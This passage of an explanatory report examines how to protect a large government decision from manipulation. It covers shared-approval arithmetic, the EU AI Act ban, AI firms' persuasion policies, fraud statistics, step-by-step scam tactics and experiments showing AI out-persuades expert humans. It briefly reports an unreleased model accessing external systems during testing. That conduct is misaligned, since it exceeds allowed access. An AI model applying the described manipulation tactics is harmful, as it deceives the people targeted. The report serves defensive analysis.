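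The assistant also has to see the attempt in time. It can't check a remark over dinner or a call on the official's private phone, and the impostors the FBI has warned about ask almost at once to move to an encrypted app. To catch more attempts, the assistant would have to listen to nearly everything, which would make it a far more valuable target for spies. Even then, many government secrets would have to be kept from it.

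The assistant's warnings also help only if the official heeds them. Pentland thinks AI should advise people and not make their decisions, at least for the next several years, because it isn't reliable enough. But an official who has come to trust the friendly colleague more than the software can read every warning and still approve the loan. Giving the assistant a veto would protect the fund from a manipulated official, but it would also let the assistant overrule an official who was right.

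## The view that protection belongs in procedures and rules

Giving the official's assistant a veto would only move the decision from one fallible judge to another. The alternative is to assume that any person or AI system may be misled, and to limit what anyone can achieve by misleading just one of them. Banks, company finance departments and armed forces have long worked this way, mostly to guard against theft, error and disobedience.

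The main attraction of procedures and rules is that they don't depend on anyone recognising manipulation. A rule that two people must approve any loan above €50 million applies to every request, honest or dishonest, and it also catches mistakes.

### What each procedure prevents

In many banks, one employee enters a large payment and another releases it, so neither can send the money alone. American missile launches also require two officers to act together. If the ministry adopted this rule, a manipulator who had won over the official would still have to win over a second person, such as the head of the budget office.

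A waiting period gives people time to notice a deception. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. If each day of waiting gave an even chance that someone would notice the trick, only one trick in eight would survive three days, and an attacker's one-in-a-hundred chance of success would fall to one in 800. With $1 billion at stake and a cost of $100,000, the attempt would still have an expected gain of about $1.15 million. Waiting therefore helps a great deal but is not enough by itself to protect a decision of this size.

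Confirmation over a second channel works against impostors. If an email gives new bank details for a supplier, a careful company phones the supplier on a number already in its files. The ministry's AI system could ask the official to confirm every large order from a separate device. That would stop someone with a stolen password, but a manipulated official would confirm the order. To help against manipulation, the system has to use the second channel to check the facts behind the order, for instance by asking the regulator whether the bank's accounts match the copy it has on file.

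Limits on what one person can order reduce what an attacker can gain by manipulating that person. At the cost and odds used earlier, a cap of $10 million per official would remove the incentive, provided it applied to the total over a month or year. Otherwise the attacker could ask for twenty loans in a row. But if AI made attempts a hundred times cheaper, the cap would have to fall to $100,000, and a reserve fund could hardly do its job under that limit.

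Someone is more likely to trace an attempt at manipulation if records are open to review. From a log of orders alone, reviewers could tell only that the official gave a genuine order. They would also need to see what the official had read, who had called, and which documents the AI system had left out of its summaries.

AI companies already apply some of these procedures to their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes approval by several people and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends measures to prevent one person from gaining access alone once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress. These measures make it harder for an employee to steal a model, but they do not limit what an executive can order it to do.

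Google DeepMind also considers misuse by its own staff and judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. A background check may find an employee with bad intentions, but it does little to stop someone from deceiving an honest employee.

### The arithmetic of shared approval

Suppose a decision is worth $1 billion to an attacker, who can spend $100,000 for a one in a hundred chance of winning over any one approver. If the decision needs only one approval, the attacker's expected gain is $9.9 million. If it needs two and the approvers judge independently, the chance of winning over both is one in ten thousand. The attempt then costs $200,000 for an average return of $100,000, so the attacker should expect to lose $100,000.

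A patient attacker can lower the average cost to $101,000 and the expected loss to $1,000 by approaching one approver first and paying for the second attempt only if the first works. A slightly larger prize would then make the attack worthwhile. The ministry can make this harder by keeping each approval secret until both are in.

Cheaper attempts also weaken the protection. If approaching each approver costs $1,000, approaching two costs $2,000 and the expected gain is $98,000. Adding a third independent approver would cut the average prize to $1,000, while approaching all three would cost $3,000.

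The case for shared approval assumes that people usually resist manipulation. If Wei Dai is right that a strong enough search can find a way to manipulate almost anyone, each approver might give way nine times in ten. Two approvers would then both give way 81% of the time, and even twenty would all give way about 12% of the time. Shared approval depends on the resistance people already have, so it works much better if Mercier is right that they are hard to manipulate.

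The calculation also assumes independence. In general,

chance of winning both = chance of winning one × chance of winning the other once the first has given way

If both approvers read the same forged accounts, the last term may be far higher than one in a hundred. The table uses the same $1 billion prize, and the attacker pays $100,000 for each person approached.

| Who must approve | Chance of success | Average prize | Cost | Expected gain |
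|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $9.9 million |
| Two people who judge independently | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Two people, where the second gives way 2% of the time once the first has | 1 in 5,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 0 |
| Two people, where the second gives way half the time once the first has | 1 in 200 | $5 million | $200,000 | $4.8 million |
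| Two people who both follow one adviser, whom the attacker approaches instead | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $9.9 million |

The result no longer holds if the approvers' decisions are even slightly linked. If the second approver gives way 2% of the time when the first has, instead of 1%, the attacker breaks even. If both follow the same adviser, the second signature adds no protection. Their decisions may be linked because the same AI system writes both people's morning summaries, or because the second signs knowing that the first is usually careful.

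To keep approvers independent, the ministry could give them different sources, different staff and AI systems from different developers. It could also choose one approver from outside, such as a bank regulator who can inspect the bank's ledgers directly. These measures cost more than requiring another signature, and the approvers can easily undo them by discussing the case informally.

Adding approvers also blocks more good decisions. If each approver wrongly refuses one sound loan in ten, requiring two approvals blocks 19% of sound loans. Requiring any two approvals out of three would cut that to about 3%, but it would roughly triple the attacker's chance, to three in ten thousand.

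### The European ban on manipulative AI

Governments can also try to restrict the attacker's tools. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose text the consultancy INNOQ reproduces, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, explains that all of the conditions must hold together:

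- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses one of the banned kinds of technique.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The Act specifies that this must happen by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

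The ban can apply even where nobody intended to manipulate, because an effect is enough. If the failing bank used an AI system to write to the official and back up its claims with forged accounts, most of the conditions would probably be met. The harm condition is less certain, because the bank might repay the loan. If the bank's chair told the same lies by telephone without using AI, the ban would not apply, though ordinary fraud law would.

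The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2, 2025. A year after it took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which describes responsibility for enforcement as scattered among many national bodies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments, in force since July 2026, that give the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and add new prohibitions. These have applied since December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

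Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 7% is €700 million. If it expected to gain €9.9 million from an attempt, a 1.4% or so chance of a fine that large would cancel the gain. The ban could therefore restrain large companies even if authorities rarely catch anyone, but only if companies believe that authorities will enforce it.

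The law also has gaps where the stakes are highest. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, apply to the prohibited practices too. An AI system that advises a military general may therefore fall outside the ban.

### What AI companies have committed to

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical. The company dropped that category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead assigns persuasion to the company's rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

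Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework as a whole split safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He also thinks that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed to fail. He was writing mainly about AI systems that act autonomously, but the objection fits persuasion well, since nobody can list in advance the messages that might work on a particular minister.

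Manipulation has since reappeared in a separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. It describes three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing a model beforehand.

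Monitoring can find a network of accounts that floods an election with false stories, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan a few letters to one official would be much harder to notice. Yet that official could cause losses above $1 billion, which is one of the criteria in OpenAI's definition of systemic risk.

Google DeepMind does set a threshold for testing, which it introduced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and still labels exploratory in the April 2026 version of its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company then has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model externally.

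Because the threshold includes the word "systematically", a model that persuades only one official in 100 would probably not reach it, but that one success would be enough for the attacker in the earlier example. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that do reach the threshold, partly because it expects the harm to arrive slowly and society to have defences against large-scale misuse. Those reasons apply better to mass persuasion than to a single order that empties a reserve fund in minutes.

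Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a section that assesses the model against the threshold and covers independent external testing. Critics doubt how much outsiders can check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April version as an improvement, but with a thin governance section and decisions that still depend on the company's internal judgement.

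Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because the company thought the ability was not yet understood well enough. Anthropic also says in Claude's Constitution that Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. That rule protects an official from Claude, but not from a different model that an attacker has trained to manipulate.

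European rules seem to be pushing companies towards a common list of risks. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks that is based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and includes harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also reports an assessment of harmful manipulation, under the company's own framework.

### Speed, waivers and hostile states

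Procedures take time, and a sound bank can fail while waiting for a second signature on its loan. The pressure to decide quickly is greater between rivals, since a company that needs a week for each decision may lose to one that needs an hour. According to AiNews, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind also considers whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker protections. Either company may therefore loosen its rules because another company has loosened its own.

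OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows that safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. These safeguards protect against misbehaving AI, and requiring a second signature would be far less expensive. The case also shows that a leading company will accept delay and expense after a serious enough scare.

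The people at the top can often waive the rules. Two American officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president alone can order the strike. The officers check codes that prove where the order came from. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. His question applies equally to a president who has been deceived.

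Companies have the same gap. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its leadership can approve or reject safety recommendations. If a minister can waive the second signature on a loan, an attacker needs to mislead only the minister, and the expected gain returns to $9.9 million. Allowing waivers only in emergencies would give the attacker a reason to invent one. Requiring outside consent for any waiver, perhaps from the central bank, and delaying rule changes by a month would be safer. Those safeguards work only if the minister can't abolish them too, so they matter most and are hardest to impose where one person holds nearly all the power.

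Rules on AI products do little about hostile states. The European Union can't fine a foreign intelligence service that runs its own model on its own computers, and OpenAI's monitoring won't cover that model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The ministry's own procedures don't depend on the attacker's cooperation, because a foreign agent needs the second signature just as a local lobbyist does, whatever AI system they use to try to get it.

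## What fraud shows about how people are deceived

A second signature protects the reserve fund only if the people who sign can usually resist deception. Fraud provides the largest body of evidence on how well people resist it. Unlike researchers, fraudsters can manipulate people for months, take their savings, and repeat whatever succeeds. But most of the evidence comes from victims who eventually realized they had been deceived.

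### What people report losing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud made up 45% of the complaints and about 85% of the losses. Each average below is the reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
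|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise (impostors who trick companies into paying them) | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| False technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and other false relationships | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
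| Phishing (fraudulent messages that seek access or data) and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

Phishing is the most common complaint, but each case costs victims little. The largest losses come from scams in which the criminal first builds a victim's trust or poses as someone the victim already trusts.

People over 60 reported $7.7 billion in losses, 59% more than a year earlier. Their average loss was $38,500, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. They filed about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, close to their share of the US population. The main reason older people lose more may be that they have more savings.

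The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, reports similar figures. According to its *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion. Impostors accounted for more than a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses, and investment scams for $7.9 billion. The FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI's centre, so its total overlaps with the FBI's.

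Criminals stole £1.28 billion from bank customers in Britain in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. Victims authorised £576 million of that themselves, because someone had deceived them about who would receive the money or why. They lost a record £221.5 million to investment scams. Nearly three quarters of the authorised cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive. The average loss in a purchase scam was £671.

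The British figures also suggest that people can learn to resist a particular trick. Criminals who posed as police or bank staff took £137.3 million in 2021 and £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment probably explain the fall. But total losses from payments that victims authorised hardly changed, at £583 million in 2021 and £576 million in 2025, because losses to other scams grew.

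### Large totals from rare successes

Most victims never complain to the authorities. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of consumer organisation. It estimates that fraud could have cost US consumers up to $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times what they reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a lower estimate for 2025, about seven times the losses reported to the FBI.

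Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about who doesn't report fraud. For Americans over 60, the FTC's estimate of 2024 losses ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. If people who lose $100,000 usually report it and people who lose $50 usually don't, counting unreported cases adds many victims but relatively little money.

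Household surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people directly. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the year to June 2026. The public made only 348,944 reports to the national fraud reporting service. But most of these incidents involve no persuasion. In the ONS survey for the year to March 2025, victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of incidents, which often involved misuse of their card or account details. Among incidents with a financial loss, 70% cost less than £250 and only 1% cost £10,000 or more.

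A single attempt to deceive someone rarely works. In a 2022 ONS survey, only 3% of people who had received a suspected phishing message replied or clicked on a link, according to Computer Weekly's *Fraudsters adapt phishing scams to exploit cost-of-living crisis*. That was still about 700,000 people. Tech Monitor adds that 11% of those who clicked gave information that criminals could use. Together, these figures imply that about one recipient in 300 gave such information.

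Criminals can profit from much lower success rates. Suppose a gang sends ten million messages and only one recipient in 100,000 pays. If each of those 100 victims loses $118,500, the average for investment complaints to the FBI, the gang collects almost $12 million. Similarly, fraud in Ireland affected only about one payment in 10,000 in 2025 but totalled €179 million (Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026)).

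Over a year, the odds for each person are worse. A US House committee found that scammers had targeted nearly 75% of Americans online and that about 15 million people fell victim in 2025, very roughly one target in fifteen, according to FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*. Scams may also be getting more effective. Of the people who reported a fraud to the FTC, 27% had lost money in 2023 and 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same.

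### A long investment scam, step by step

Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, more than to any other scheme the FBI tracks. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to write the messages. Many of the scams begin as a friendship or romance and take weeks or months.

**Contact.** The scammer's first message usually asks for nothing, so people who would be wary of a request have nothing to refuse. It may be a friendly greeting on a dating app or a text that seems meant for someone else. The scammer soon moves the conversation to a private messaging service, where a moderator is unlikely to interrupt.

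Some investment scammers build trust by chatting with the victim every day about work, meals and family, mentioning successful investments only in passing. Some victims are lonely, but the method also exploits the sensible habit of trusting people who have been kind and consistent for a long time. Scammers may also invite the victim into a group of supposed investment experts. If ten members describe their profits, the victim seems to have ten witnesses, although one gang may be writing all the messages.

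The victim deposits perhaps $500 on a trading platform that the gang secretly controls. The screen shows a profit, and the gang may let the victim withdraw some of it. The victim has now tested the platform, as a careful person would. But the payment is almost no evidence of honesty, because a thief who hopes to take $100,000 will pay out $600 as readily as an honest broker would.

**A larger deposit.** The invented profits grow, and the scammer suggests investing more and may offer a loan. A further $20,000 seems modest next to a displayed balance of $80,000. The victim is also reluctant to doubt the scheme, because that would mean admitting that the earlier deposits were a mistake and that the friend is a fraud. Romance scams in Britain are similar. According to UK Finance, victims make an average of 9.7 payments, usually starting with smaller amounts.

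When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the platform first demands a tax or fee. Suppose the screen shows $200,000 and the fee is $10,000. A victim who sees even a one in ten chance that the balance is real would value that chance at $20,000, so paying seems worthwhile. The victim has calculated correctly from a wrong estimate, because the balance does not exist. After the scam ends, the hope of undoing the loss leaves people vulnerable to other criminals, who offer to recover the money for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025.

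Victims often don't notice a scam while it is under way. In an operation to find people in the middle of these scams, 77% of the 8,103 victims the FBI contacted did not know they were being deceived, according to Retirement Scam Guide's *The Scale of Elder Fraud in 2025*.

Many victims do check, but the scammer controls the evidence they check. Mercier's account of vigilance allows for this, since people judge a source partly by its record, and the scammer manufactures a good one. Someone could use the same method on the ministry official without any romance or cryptocurrency. A colleague who passes on accurate news about small banks for six months would give up little and earn the official's trust, and could then lie about the one loan that matters.

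### Impersonating the head of a company

A criminal who impersonates a company head exploits the trust that employees already have in that person. The criminal breaks into or imitates the head's email account and asks someone in finance for an urgent payment. The employee is used to obeying the head and may find it awkward to ask for proof. The urgency discourages checking, and a cover story about a confidential takeover gives the employee a reason not to consult colleagues.

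AI has also made voices and faces easier to imitate. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the firm's finance chief, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call on which the finance chief and several colleagues appeared. Seeing several familiar faces used to be a good way to confirm a request, but these were all deepfakes, meaning AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

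A finance director in Singapore fell for a similar video call in March 2025 and transferred about $499,000. When the impostors asked for another $1.4 million, the director, who had believed them shortly before, became suspicious and alerted the bank. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money. In the $129 million case that US prosecutors brought in 2026, the accused allegedly imitated lawyers as well as executives, which would give a victim two apparently independent sources.

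Companies reported to the FBI that they lost about $30 million in 2025 to business email compromise involving AI, around 1% of all reported losses from this type of fraud. The true share is probably higher, since victims often can't tell whether an email or voice was generated by AI.

British figures give some reason for optimism. Banks recorded 461 cases of criminals impersonating a chief executive or other senior official in 2021 but only 197 in 2025, when losses were £5.6 million. UK Finance attributes the fall to the industry's investment in prevention and customer education. Deepfakes improved greatly over those years, so better imitations evidently do not defeat a company that checks new bank details and phones back to confirm them. Companies are harder to protect when a payment looks routine, and UK Finance notes that fraudulent payments are harder to spot because businesses often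 make large genuine ones.

### Why mass scammers make implausible claims

Many scam emails tell absurd stories, such as that of a Nigerian prince who needs help moving a fortune. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why this might be profitable in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes hours, and most people who reply will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd story puts those people off at the start, so the scammer spends time only on the most credulous.

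In simplified form, the scammer's profit is

profit = payers × G − non-payers × C

where payers and non-payers are people who reply, G is the gain from each payer after expenses, and C is the cost of a conversation with someone who never pays. Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, G is $2,000 and C is $20.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply and eventually pay | 80 | 40 |
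| People who reply but never pay | 20,000 | 500 |
| Gain from payers | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of wasted conversations | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | −$240,000 | $70,000 |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs 20 cents | $156,000 | $79,900 |

The absurd story drives away half of the people who would have paid, but almost all of those who would have wasted the scammer's time. Herley's argument is a mathematical model, not a study of scammers' accounts, so some scammers may write absurd emails just because they write badly.

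If Herley is right, mass scams have a low success rate partly because scammers deliberately write messages that put most people off. Most people see through these messages, but that is little evidence of how they would fare against one written to convince them.

Someone who wants to manipulate one particular official cannot use the strategy Herley describes. The attacker gains nothing if a more credulous official replies, and an absurd message would put the only useful target on guard. With a $1 billion decision at stake, the attacker can also afford to spend $100,000 on a single person. The best plan, unlike that of the Nigerian email, is therefore to study the official and make the story as plausible as possible.

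Cheap AI conversation makes the two kinds of attack more alike. In the last row of the table, an AI system cuts the cost of a wasted conversation from $20 to 20 cents, which makes the plausible story the more profitable one. It also reaches twice as many victims, including people who would not have believed the prince's story. Scammers can then afford to spend weeks on people who are unlikely to pay. With human labour, a reply is worth pursuing only if the chance of payment is above about 1 in 100, but at 20 cents a chance of 1 in 10,000 is enough.

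Scammers have begun to make this change. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the scam industry and estimated that 87% of the work consists of routine conversation that AI could take over. The researchers also ran a small blinded trial in which participants chatted for a week with a human operator and an AI system. Each then made a harmless request, and 46% of participants did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human. The trial shows that AI can win trust over a week, but it didn't test how often AI could get people to hand over their savings.

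### Experiments with fake phishing emails

Phishing experiments can measure success rates directly, because researchers know who received each email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups. One group received untargeted phishing emails. The others received emails tailored to each person, written by human experts, by an AI system working alone, or by an AI system with some human help. The AI system first searched the internet for information about each participant, and found accurate and useful material in 88% of cases.

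| Email | Share of participants who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | 12% |
| Targeted, by human experts | 54% |
| Targeted, by AI alone | 54% |
| Targeted, by AI with human help | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%. The experiment can't show that AI exactly equals human experts, but the gap between targeted and untargeted emails is too large to be due to chance. Clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than sending money. If one in nine of those who clicked then gave away something useful, as in the British survey, a targeted email would succeed about 6% of the time.

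Older people did not do noticeably worse with untargeted emails. In 2025 Reuters and Heiding sent phishing emails written by popular chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The studies differ too much to compare closely, but the result does not suggest that age alone makes people easy to deceive.

Companies mostly respond to phishing by training their staff, but the largest trials of this training are discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego health system. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training, or none, which followed whenever an employee clicked on a link. On average, the rate at which trained employees fell for the emails was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the rate for untrained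 employees. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had completed it long before.

One reason is that few employees paid attention to the lessons. In most cases they spent less than a minute on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with.

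The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about updating their email password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. An attacker therefore gains more by testing several messages than the employer gains by training staff.

An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that training could even do harm. Employees who saw a training page after clicking on a fake phishing email became more likely to click on later ones, perhaps because they assumed that the company was protecting them. Asking staff to report suspicious emails did work. Enough of them did so quickly enough for the company to detect new attacks while they were still spreading. A group can therefore be hard to deceive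 even if many of its members are easily fooled, provided that one person's suspicion reaches the others in time.

### A few people, or most people at some moment

The share of the San Diego employees who had clicked at least once kept rising, from about 10% in the first month to more than half by the eighth. It would have levelled off quickly if the same few gullible people were responsible for most failures. It also ended far above the 31% who fell for the most successful email, so different people must have fallen for different messages.

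Low click rates for each email can add up. If the same 7% of staff fell for every email, ten emails would still catch only 7%, but if a random 7% fell for each one, ten emails would catch 52% of staff at least once. The trial falls between these two cases, since some people clicked repeatedly, but it is much closer to the second. Although most people resist at any given moment, most can be caught when the right message reaches them at the right time.

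That conclusion is well supported for small mistakes such as clicking a link, but less certain for large ones. People have many chances to notice a scam that takes months, and only a small minority ever lose their savings to one. Losses of that size do seem to depend on the fraudster finding a few people at a bad time, such as after a bereavement or during money problems. An attacker who has chosen one official can't look for someone more vulnerable, but can wait until that official is having a bad time.

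Education offers no obvious protection against fraud. The ONS found that people with degrees were more likely to be victims than people without qualifications, as were people in households with incomes of £52,000 or more compared with those in the poorest households. This does not show that graduates are more gullible, because most of the incidents involved no contact with the offender, and wealthier people probably have more cards and accounts to misuse. Tech Monitor reports that people aged 35 to 44, rather than pensioners, were the most likely to respond to phishing in 2022.

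No fraud survey covers ministers or company heads as a group. The nearest evidence comes from finance staff, who handle payments for a living and have still sent millions to impostors. They knew how to judge a payment but were deceived about who was requesting it. An official who understands banks very well could likewise mistake an impostor for a colleague.

Powerful people also lose some of the usual warning signs. The public is advised to distrust anyone who demands secrecy and a quick decision, but a finance official handles secret and urgent requests every week, and most of them are real. The official's staff can help only if the official lets them check these requests. Employees who hesitate to question an email from their boss may also hesitate to question a decision the boss has already made.

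The evidence from fraud only partly supports Wei Dai's view. Criminals succeed with false identities, forged evidence and patiently built friendships, and there is no sign in the records that they have found messages that override a person's judgement. But an attacker doesn't need such messages if ordinary deception works often enough. In the earlier example, an attempt to sway a $1 billion decision breaks even if it succeeds one time in 10,000, and even untargeted phishing gets something useful from about one recipient in 300. Approving a loan is a far bigger step than typing in a password, so the success rate with the official could be much lower, but the attempt would still be worthwhile unless the rate were more than thirty times lower.

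## How well AI persuades, in experiments and outside them

Fraudsters already succeed without AI. Whether AI makes manipulation more effective, as well as cheaper, depends partly on how it compares with people who persuade for a living. Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. But results varied widely across studies, and three of the seven tested only GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 writing short, one-off messages. Newer experiments test later models in conversation and compare them with much more skilled human persuaders.

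### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, and rated the policy again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

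The weakest human persuaders were 132 members of the public. To find better ones, the researchers held a three-week tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters. Four were world champions, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group except the members of the public won £1,000.

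| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of these leads are too large to be due to chance. In the first two experiments, the AI's average effect was about 14 points, while the best individual persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

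Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under those limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

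So the AI probably won by saying more. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect. The experiment can't show that the claims alone made the difference, because the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, and a long, instant answer may also make its writer seem knowledgeable. However, participants' ratings support the idea that the claims mattered. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings by about 12 points for the strength of its arguments and for how much people learned from it, but only by about half as much for how enjoyable and understanding it was.

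There is no sign here of the strange inputs that Wei Dai worried would override a person's judgement. A human team with a day to prepare could also assemble 37 relevant claims. But if the official in the ministry needed five minutes to check each claim, checking them all for a single conversation would take about three hours.

The set-up also favoured the AI in some ways. Everyone had to type, the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, and they could not start writing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues add that human persuaders may do better face to face, and the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience knows and trusts.

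### Where the persuasive power comes from

An earlier and larger study had already pointed to information as the main cause. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

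The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, and made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the models knew only such things as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, so the result doesn't rule out the common fear that AI could manipulate people by tailoring arguments to them. A colleague who knows that the official feels guilty about an earlier bank failure has much more useful information.

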